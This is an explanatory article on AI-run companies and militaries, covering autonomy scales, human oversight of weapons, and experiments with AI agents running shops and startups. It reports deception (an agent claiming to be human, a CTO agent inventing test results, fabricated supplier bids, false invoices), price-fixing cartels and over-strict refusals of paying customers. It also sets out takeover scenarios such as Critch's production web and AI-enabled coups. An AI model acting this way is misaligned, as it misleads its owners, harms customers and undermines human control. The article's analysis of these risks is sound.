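# Automated companies and automated militaries: how AI-run organisations could change the balance of power

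## What are automated companies and automated militaries?

An automated company is a firm in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do most of the work and make most of the management decisions. An automated military is an armed force in which machines do most of the fighting, support and operational planning that people used to do. A company can automate its work or its management without automating the other. A car plant full of robots may still have human managers at every level, while a delivery firm may let software hire, schedule and dismiss human drivers. An automated company has automated most of both, and a fully automated one has no human workers or managers, though it can still have human owners.

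Interest in such organisations comes largely from a worry about power. Companies and armies have always needed many people, which has given workers, soldiers and officials some leverage over those who command them. Replacing people with machines could reduce that leverage. It could also make some companies and states much stronger than their rivals.

### From tools to whole organisations

Automated companies and automated militaries are built from AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a payment system, without a person approving each step. Agents vary widely in how much they do alone, and engineers were grading machines on this long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan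 and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role that remains for the user. In its running example, a user asks an agent to help her understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. As an "operator", she plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. As a "collaborator", she divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time. As a "consultant", she lets the agent plan and carry out the project, and gives it feedback and preferences along the way. As an "approver", she hears from the agent only when it needs permission for a risky step, and as an "observer", she only watches. Most agents fall short of full autonomy, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales.

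Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Evidence of what AI could do in a company therefore does not establish what the company lets it do, or vice versa. The "user" in their scheme can also be another AI system. An organisation could have an approver for every agent and still have no people in it, so a scale for whole organisations has to track where the humans are.

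| Stage | In a company | In an armed force |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | People do each job and use AI for parts of it, such as drafting a letter | Analysts use software to sort drone video; officers choose every target |
| Agents under human managers | Agents handle whole tasks, such as refunds or bookkeeping; people set the goals and check the results | Machines patrol and intercept; officers plan the operations and supervise |
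| Automated management | Agents assign and review the work of other agents; people remain as executives and in jobs that machines do badly | Planning software directs machines across a campaign; people remain as senior commanders |
| No human below the top | Only the owners, or a board acting for them, stand above the AI systems | Only the head of state or government stands above the machines |

OpenAI has used its own five-stage scale for AI development. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), stage three is agents that can act for a user over several days, and stage five is AI systems that can function as an entire organisation.

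A real organisation may not move up the scale evenly. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, companies lose most of their human managers before their manual workers, because cheap general-purpose robots arrive late. Most countries in the story still legally require human directors, but the directors rely on AI for much or all of their work. Any such scale is hard to apply because a person can formally hold a post after AI has taken over its decisions.

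### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop", a term first used for machines and weapons, is a common shorthand for human control. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives the usual definitions in his 2014 essay *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

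Suppose a customer asks an online shop for an $80 refund. With a human in the loop, an AI agent reads the complaint, checks the order and proposes a payment, and a clerk approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent pays at once while a supervisor watches the stream of payments and can halt it. With humans out of the loop, the agent pays and no employee is in a position to stop it. A shop can mix these arrangements, for example by putting a human in the loop only for claims above $100.

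Missile defence works in a similar way, but much faster. The American Patriot and Aegis systems shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, and both have a mode in which the crew must authorise each engagement. They also have wartime modes in which the system, once a person activates it, fires at every threat that meets its criteria. The crew can then shut it down, which puts them on the loop. But Scharre warns that they may not know anything is wrong until the system has hit something it should not have, and unlike a mistaken refund, a strike cannot be reversed. Lethal weapons with the human fully out of the loop were rare when he wrote. His main example was the Israeli Harpy, which flies over a wide area looking for enemy radars and dives into any that fit its programming.

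An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Harpy and a Patriot battery in its wartime mode both qualify. A decision-support system only recommends targets or plans and leaves the formal decision to a person. The legal difference is large, but the practical difference can be small if the person has a few seconds for each recommendation and no independent way to check it.

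Some specialists would drop the "loop" wording. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) objects that it suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack, since a pilot cannot recall many guided missiles after launch. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that revised American policy on autonomous weapons, would rather ask whether an accountable person made an informed decision before the use of force. He gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected navy ships since 1980. A human normally controls it directly, but the operator switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. Horowitz argues that the operator exercises human judgment in deciding to make that switch, as does the commander in authorising it beforehand.

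The objection has merit, but the terms are still useful if we specify which decision they describe. Scharre similarly argues that the word "autonomy" means little until someone names the task. A missile that steers itself towards an aircraft the pilot chose performs a different task from one that chooses the aircraft. Likewise, an AI agent may issue refunds without asking anyone, under a policy that managers wrote, or it may also write the policy. Only in the second case has the company begun to automate management.

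### Three balances of power

A balance of power is how the ability to compel or resist others is divided, usually among states. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that new technology shifts this balance mainly by military and economic means, and that no country keeps military superiority for long without an economy to support it. Automated companies therefore matter to the balance between states, as automated militaries do.

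A balance of power also exists between firms and states. Governments can tax, regulate or break up a company, and a company can bargain with its assets or with technology that the government needs. Most governments of any size are currently in the stronger position. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world output, though one country may earn close to a quarter. The profile also describes a fictional future in which AI companies generate most federal tax revenue by 2032, and one of them supplies security systems and AI advisers to the government council that oversees it. Such a company would have much more bargaining power.

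The balance between rulers and the ruled is within a single state, between a president or junta and the state's citizens and soldiers. Companies have a smaller version of it, between staff and the owners and executives above them.

Automation can strengthen an actor on one of these balances while weakening it on another. A government that automated its army quickly might pull ahead of its neighbours, become dependent on the firm that supplied the machines, and need its own soldiers much less, all in the same decade. Who gains from automation therefore depends on which balance one is considering.

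### Why organisations need cooperation

Large organisations need the cooperation of many people to act, and those people can withhold it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. 80,000 Hours infers that anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade a large workforce that the project is good, or at least acceptable.

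Workers who object can strike, which reduces output until the strike ends. They can also resign and take their skills with them. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, or carry it out so slowly that it fails. Anyone inside an organisation can report wrongdoing to a court, a regulator or a newspaper, and one person with access to the right documents may be enough.

Workers and soldiers don't have a veto. Employers can replace strikers, commanders can punish soldiers who disobey, and ordinary people have carried out terrible orders throughout history. The claim is only that a plan that needs thousands of people to cooperate is slower, more expensive and more likely to leak than one that needs a dozen. An AI workforce would remove that obstacle unless its makers built in some capacity to refuse. Even a fully automated company would still depend on electricity, computer chips and customers.

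The independence of staff also causes problems for employers, which economists call the principal–agent problem. A principal (an owner, a general, a voter) relies on an agent to act on the principal's behalf, but the agent also wants other things, and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. ("Agent" here covers people as well as AI agents.) A shopkeeper cannot tell whether her clerk examined a refund claim or approved it unread to clear the queue. She can watch him more closely, tie his pay to results or write a longer contract, but each remedy costs money, and no contract covers every case. The problem is worse in teams, because when many people produce one result it is hard to tell who slacked.

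A clerk can use the same freedom to skip checks or to refuse to falsify the accounts. Perfectly obedient labour would do neither. This is why automation attracts employers and commanders, and also why it worries people who think about abuses of power.

It is much less certain that AI labour would be so obedient. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, whereas developers could in principle design AI agents that have no inclination to shirk and so need much less monitoring. They also see a close parallel between training AI systems and writing contracts. A developer cannot specify in advance everything the system should value, just as an employer cannot write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what goals a trained system is pursuing. AI researchers call this the alignment problem.

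In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He expects the principal-agent problem to disappear between boss and staff, but to grow worse between the AIs that run the firm and the outside shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. A head of state with an automated general staff would be in much the same position as those shareholders. If Patel is right, the person at the top might not control the organisation even if every AI inside it obeyed its superiors. A disobedient machine would not necessarily replace the check that human soldiers and employees had provided, because it might disobey for reasons they would not share.

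### Where the question came from

Scholars of international relations studied the question as it applies to states. Horowitz's 2018 article examined how narrow AI (systems built for one constrained task) might affect military power and competition between countries. At the time, the American armed forces were only starting to use algorithms to analyse drone video.

The idea of the automated company entered the discussion through writing on catastrophic risk. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without humans and gradually stops taking human values into account. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) credits him with the idea and develops it into the "production web", a set of automated companies that trade with one another until people can no longer steer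 them. Critch told several versions of the story, with managers losing their jobs first in one and engineers in another.

By 2025 AI agents were on sale, and a wider range of writers took up the subject. Patel published his essay on automated firms in January. Hadfield and Koh's survey followed in September as a chapter for a handbook on the economics of transformative AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) listed takeover by the humans who control advanced AI as a separate danger from AI systems escaping control. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state.

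## How much of a company can AI run today?

AI agents can already do much of the work of a small company, including some of the management. They find suppliers, set prices, build websites, interview job applicants and answer customers. But in the public experiments up to December 2026, agents have rarely made a profit from a real business. People have also had to sign documents, provide the money and fix mistakes.

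### A shop in an office

In the best-documented experiment, *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius and running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat. Andon Labs' staff refilled the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

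Claudius lost money, often through mistakes that a human shopkeeper would be unlikely to make. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it began stocking metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It agreed that this was unwise, but was offering discounts again within days. For part of two days, it also claimed to be a human who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

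Andon Labs had similar trouble with its other agents. According to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of them had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

Anthropic blamed much of the failure on missing tools and poor instructions, and tested that explanation in a second phase. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a shop run by newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5) with a customer database, an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and a web browser. The business opened branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring the agent to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Since Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the rules together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

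Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. A fully automated company could have this problem at every level of management, because managers that make the same mistakes as their subordinates are unlikely to catch them. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate.

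The agents were still easy to fool, and their knowledge of the law was patchy. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that the United States had banned such deals in 1958. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The *Wall Street Journal* later let its reporters test a similar kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. A large automated company might have customers who spend the day trying to trick it, unlike most shops, because a successful fraud would be worth much more than free snacks.

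### A simulated year

All of those results are from 2025, and the models have improved a lot since. This is easiest to see in a simulation, where every model gets the same task. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

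Claude Opus 4.6 scored just over $8,000 early in 2026, and Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in the summer. By late September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach $63,000, about four times as much. The best AI score has grown by about $822 a month. At that rate, AI would need almost five more years to reach the human figure, but I would not put much weight on a linear trend based on a few models.

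Some of the gains also came from dishonesty. In a version where several agents compete, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids during its record-setting run. Simulated suppliers do not sue or stop answering emails, so the scores may overstate what the same conduct would earn in a real market.

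### Managing people

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude. Luna had $100,000, a corporate credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). It picked the stock, which included candles, snacks and books about AI, and interviewed and hired the staff. It also found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. But it failed to schedule anyone for opening day, SFist (2026) reported.

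After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a *New York Times* article. Rent for that period comes to $30,000. Luna, the AI agent running the shop, had three employees by then and had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Staff came in late 27 times, and Luna told them not to worry. It also posted one employee's salary in a public channel. One employee told the *Times* that they have to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

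The loss by itself is weak evidence against AI managers. Many boutiques fail under human owners, nobody ran a comparable shop with a human manager, and Andon Labs' founders did not expect to make money. The staffing mistakes are stronger evidence, because avoiding them takes no business talent.

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. By early May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Mona knew the kitchen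 only through what people told it, so it relied on the staff for common sense as well as labour.

### Starting a company from nothing

An online business avoids most of these physical problems. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), three of the newest models each founded five real companies. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Each company had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and 77 hours to make a profit. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

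| Model | Sales across five companies | Revenue | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 companies lost money. Astra came first by doing little. It spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. An agent that did nothing would have ranked higher, because it would have lost nothing. Fable's results are more informative because it found things that strangers would pay for, mainly energy-code reports for builders and funeral programmes printed the same day. But it overspent on advertising. The funeral business took in $338 and lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against roughly 4% for a typical business run by people. Three days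 is also very little time to recover the cost of launching a company, so the test doesn't show whether Fable's better ideas would have become profitable with more time.

The losses exclude the cost of running the models, which can exceed the capital invested. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each. One agent sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Another was inactive for over 40 hours. These agents had far fewer rules than the ones in Andon Labs' test and used different models, so the two tests are only loosely comparable.

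Longer experiments have turned up a different kind of failure, in which an agent gets stuck repeating itself. Andon Labs gave four agents $20 each to run radio stations, and over five months the stations earned a few hundred dollars in total, according to *Može li umjetna inteligencija samostalno voditi radio stanicu?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. The presenter running on Google's Gemini used the phrase "Stay in the manifest" in about 99% of its commentary for 84 days in a row, which a human producer would presumably have stopped early on.

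An owner may not find out about such failures if the agents also write the progress reports. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which AI agents filled the posts of executives and employees. He described it in a November 2025 *Wired* article, *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*. His chief technology officer, an agent, told him that user testing had finished and that the app's performance on phones was up 40%, but none of this had happened. Ratliff's agents had no obvious reason to deceive him, yet he still could not rely on what they told him, so he had a principal–agent problem without the usual conflict of interest.

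Some technology executives expected much more by now. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in early 2024 that he and his friends had a betting pool on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. Asked in May 2025 when it would arrive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said 2026. People often cite Base44, an app-building tool that Maor Shlomo sold to the website company Wix after six months, as progress towards it. Entrepreneur's *4 AI Prompts to Build a One-Person Business in 2026* puts the price at roughly $80 million and describes a founder with no employees. That price is less than a tenth of the predicted value, and Base44 had eight employees at the time of the sale, according to press reports. It shows that a very small team can build a valuable company quickly, but people were still running it.

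### Work inside established firms

Agents do better when they work within an existing company that gives them well-defined tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

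A success rate of 46% is useful to a researcher who can check the results and redo the failures, but much less useful to a company with no people in it. If a project takes five such tasks in a row, each depends on the one before, and no one repairs a failure, the whole project succeeds about 2% of the time. At 79% per task, it succeeds 31% of the time. Real agents can fix some of their own errors, so the true odds are better. Still, compounding failures help explain how models that do so well on single tasks can lose money running a shop.

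Most businesses are nowhere near this stage. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. "Use" can mean anything from drafting letters to running a refund desk. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 37% of the companies it surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. The two surveys cover different companies, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but neither is evidence that firms have handed over their management to AI.

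Skyfall AI, another start-up, plans to buy an existing company and put an AI in charge, which would test this directly. The company would already have customers, suppliers and past accounts, so if profits then fell, it would be harder than in the experiments above to blame a bad location or a lack of time.

### The people in "zero-human" companies

Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of businesses with no human "decision-makers", though such businesses could still employ people. Roughly, agents do the work that can be done on a computer, such as purchasing, pricing, advertising and correspondence, while people catch the errors and do the physical work, such as making coffee and unlocking the door.

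People also hold every position that matters for legal or banking purposes. Andon Labs signed the lease for the San Francisco shop, obtained the permits and is the legal employer of its staff. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the pay. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius had no way to pay for goods, so that a person would see each purchase first. In a test that was supposed to allow no human help, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its companies and filed 21 requests for help.

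In Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna similarly writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to a "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. The people on such a board may do very little in a normal week, but they still control the company because they can overrule the agent, cut off its money or shut it down.

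Andon Labs has about ten people, according to Bug, and is behind a shop, a café, four radio stations and a changing collection of online companies. All of these businesses involve humans, and most lose money. But if AI agents become good enough to make such companies profitable, a group of that size could own and direct a great many of them.

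## Would AI-run companies outcompete companies run by people?

AI-run companies would probably outcompete human-run ones in most office work if AI could do that work as reliably as people. Experiments so far suggest that it can't, so the debate is mostly about future systems. Few writers deny that automated firms would have some large advantages. Writers disagree about how quickly those advantages would overcome physical limits, laws and habits.

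### Copying good employees

Dwarkesh Patel makes the most detailed case for automated firms in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He assumes that AI can do basically anything a person can, and asks what a company could do if its employees were software. He is 25% sure that his answer is roughly right.

Today, a company that wants more good engineers has to find, hire and train them. If the engineer is a program, the company trains it once and runs as many copies as it has chips for. It can also copy a whole team that has worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Managers can be copied too. Google has about 30,000 middle managers, and Patel imagines replacing them all with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could check every change to the company's code and answer every customer.

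The copies could then merge what they learn. A human chief executive knows a large company mainly through meetings and summaries. In the firm Patel describes, the copies report to a central AI and share information in the numerical form that the models use internally, which carries more detail than words. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". If one copy found that a supplier was watering down its paint, all the others could have that information within minutes.

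The company could also pay for more computing so that its AI executives can think longer about the most important decisions, whereas human executives have limited hours. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on this, for example to simulate how regulators would respond if it bought eBay. For routine jobs, the company would instead distil the large model into smaller, cheaper specialised models, such as one that only runs data centres.

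The last step in Patel's argument is selection among firms, an idea he takes from the essayist Gwern Branwen. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Companies vary and bad ones go bankrupt, but Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that good ones cannot replicate. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent company successful. Gwern thinks this is why the average company, leaving aside new technology, seems little more efficient than it was 50 years ago. An automated firm could copy its entire staff into a new industry, see which copies did well, and copy those again.

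Copying is the most secure of these steps, because software is already cheap to copy. Merging is much more speculative. Today's teams of AI agents still miscommunicate. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) reports that Mert Cemri and colleagues found 14 types of failure in 1,600 records of agent teams at work. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of the same research, sorts the failures into poor task specification, coordination and checking of results. Patel has far more capable systems in mind, so these failures don't refute him, but being digital evidently isn't enough to make workers coordinate well.

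Selection also requires variation, and perfect copies don't vary, so the firm would have to alter some of them deliberately and accept that many would do worse. Copying the staff also doesn't copy the firm's customers, licences or premises.

These advantages also apply mainly when AI-run companies compete with human-run ones. If every firm can rent the same AI workers, none gains an edge by doing so. Patel expects automated firms to compete on private data and designs. General Motors could copy an AI engineer as good as any at Tesla and still lack the driving data behind Tesla's self-driving software.

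### How large would the companies be?

If a firm can copy any worker it needs, it may have little reason to buy anything from other firms. Economists have asked since the 1930s why one big company doesn't do everything. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that using a market has costs, such as those of finding a supplier, haggling and enforcing the contract. A company avoids these costs by doing the work itself, but then it has to pay managers and put up with their mistakes. It grows until doing one more task in-house would cost as much as paying another firm to do it.

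Suppose a furniture maker can pay a courier $95 per delivery, plus $15 in staff time to find couriers and settle disputes. Its own drivers would cost $100 per delivery, plus $20 for management. The courier is cheaper, at $110 rather than $120, so the company uses it. If AI cuts the management cost to $5, the company's own drivers cost $105 and it brings deliveries in-house. By this reasoning, Patel expects automated firms to be much larger than today's. But AI agents could also find couriers and negotiate with them. If that $15 fell to $5 as well, the courier would be cheaper again, at $100.

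Automation therefore makes firms larger only if it reduces the costs of management by more than it reduces the costs of trade. Hadfield and Koh give some reasons to expect this, besides the lower cost of monitoring AI workers. Human firms are limited because people can't put everything they know into words, and AI firms might not share this limit. An automated firm might also improve as it grows, because its agents would generate training data as they worked and every copy could use the result. But Hadfield and Koh also expect AI agents to make it much easier to search for products and compare prices, which favours buying from others.

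A very large firm would have to plan internally much of what separate companies now settle by trading. Soviet planners tried this for a whole economy and lacked the computing power. Gwern points out that companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, but he doubts that computing power is enough, because a planner also has to find out whether the plan was any good.

Managers inside a company judge plans by quick measures, such as the number of daily users, which can be misleading. Profit and bankruptcy are slower and cruder measures. Bankruptcy shows that some of the millions of decisions a company made were wrong, but not which ones. The advantage of profit and bankruptcy is that no company can lose money forever, however good its internal figures look.

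Gwern illustrates this with an experiment in which DeepMind trained AI agents to play a team video game. Each agent learned quickly from the points it scored during a match. But an agent can collect points while its team loses, so the researchers also replaced the agents that won less often with altered copies of those that won more. Profit and loss select among companies in a similar way. Patel accepts this argument, and it is one reason he doesn't think a single firm would inevitably take over the economy. But this selection may be weak for a very rich firm. Gwern notes that the retailer Sears took decades to fail.

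### Pressure to automate

Owners might automate their companies even if they would rather not. Andrew Critch describes how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his "production web" scenario, software first advises managers and soon does their jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies negotiate faster than people can, so they increasingly trade with one another, first in industries such as construction and utilities. They stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow. Eventually they can supply all their own needs and no longer depend on human customers. The scenario ends with the companies using up farmland, water and oxygen until people die out.

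Nobody in the story can stop this by refusing to take part. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who gets distracted hurries to catch up while the rest keep going. A director who halts automation loses business to a rival, and her shareholders can replace her. Governments also face this pressure. In one version, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch concludes that making any single company safe would not be enough, and that societies would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

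Competition is a much better explanation for why companies would automate than for why they would turn against people. An automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could be just as fast as one that didn't, and it would have reason to protect the farmland and oxygen its shareholders need. The bad outcome also requires the assumption that people can't tell what the AI systems are really pursuing. Critch makes this assumption in his story, where the directors can't work out whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it.

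Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model by Ely and Szentes (2023) that depends on a similar assumption. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or more machines. Some are "mutants" that tend to multiply faster. If buyers cannot reliably tell the mutants from ordinary machines, the mutants spread until the whole economy consists of machines making machines, and people consume nothing. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether inspectors could detect the tendency to multiply faster.

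Automated companies might also prefer to trade with one another because they could trust one another more. In the prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs can cooperate anyway if they can read each other's code. For example, if both sides use a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, neither gains by switching to one that cheats. Real companies would find this harder because they keep their best models secret, and nobody can yet read a large neural network and predict what it will do.

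There is better evidence that automated sellers can avoid competing on price. In experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations, which began using such software in 2017. An automated firm could therefore be more profitable than a human-run one without being more efficient. Economists know much less about how AI agents would behave in a whole economy. Hadfield and Koh found few tests of agents in groups, and warn that small differences from human behaviour could have large effects once many agents interact.

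*Looking back from 2041* imagines the same competitive pressure with a milder result. The first fully automated companies appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Later in the decade, many slow adopters go out of business because they can't match their rivals' prices. Human boards remain, at least formally. Huge conglomerates form, but regulators break them up, and do so more readily than before because a break-up usually reduces efficiency less. This is plausible, since each half could keep a full copy of the management. Automated firms in the story also cause less harm of the kind that ends in court than the human-run firms they replaced.

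The author offers this as one possible path, not a prediction. Firms that refuse to automate do badly both here and in Critch's story. The main difference is that here governments can still act against the companies.

### Bottlenecks

The work that AI can't speed up limits how much a company gains from speeding up the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of it ten times faster. Those 90 days become 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster overall. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which here is 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10).

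| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another, so a company that can start the slow parts early would speed up by more than it predicts. Even with a 5.3-fold speedup, a firm that delivers in 19 days has a large advantage over one that needs 100. Bottlenecks limit how fast automated companies could grow, but they give little protection to human-run competitors unless the automated company cannot do the remaining work at all or customers are mainly paying for the human part.

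Physical work is the most obvious bottleneck. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote the researcher Karen Levy on what truck drivers do besides driving. Drivers also inspect the truck twice a day, secure the load, make repairs, deal with paperwork and sometimes unload the freight. An AI-run haulage firm could still hire people to do these tasks, as Andon Labs' shop did, so this bottleneck may keep people employed as workers but not as managers.

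Regulation can slow every company equally. If the law requires a person to approve each loan, an automated bank has to wait for that approval like any other bank. This reduces its advantage, unless it can move to a country without the rule.

Customers and suppliers also have to trust a company. Firms deal with strangers partly because they can look up a partner's record and sue if something goes wrong. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no comparable system of registration and records. A company with an identifiable person in charge might win business for that reason alone, at least until such a system exists.

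Copies of the same AI also make the same mistakes. Suppose a chain has 1,000 shops, and each shop's manager has a 1% chance of badly mispricing the stock on a given day. If the managers are humans who err independently, about ten shops get it wrong each day, and almost never more than 25. If they are identical AIs facing the same situation, every shop gets it wrong on one day in 100, and none do on the other 99. The average number of mistakes is the same, but only the AI-run chain risks ruin in an afternoon. If competitors use the same model, they could fail on the same day. Hadfield and Koh cite the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading.

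Human oversight is also a bottleneck, and companies will be tempted to remove it. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) of who should go last in a chain of decision-makers. Each decision-maker's score is the probability of correcting an error divided by the probability of introducing a new one, and whoever has the highest score should go last. If a manager corrects 50% of errors and introduces new ones 5% of the time, she scores 10. An AI that corrects 60% of errors and introduces new ones 2% of the time scores 30, so putting the manager last would make decisions worse as well as slower. Hadfield and Koh also cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than people and AI together.

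But someone has to decide what counts as an error. The owners of an automated company may understand too little of what it does to judge this, and they couldn't tell from high profits alone whether the AI managers had broken the law to earn them. So they might reasonably keep a slower human manager, and lose some business as a result.

### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known critics of the idea that AI will transform the economy suddenly. They accept that AI may become far more capable, but argue that companies benefit only after someone has turned a capability into a product and organisations have learned to use it, which usually takes decades. For example, electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around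 production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

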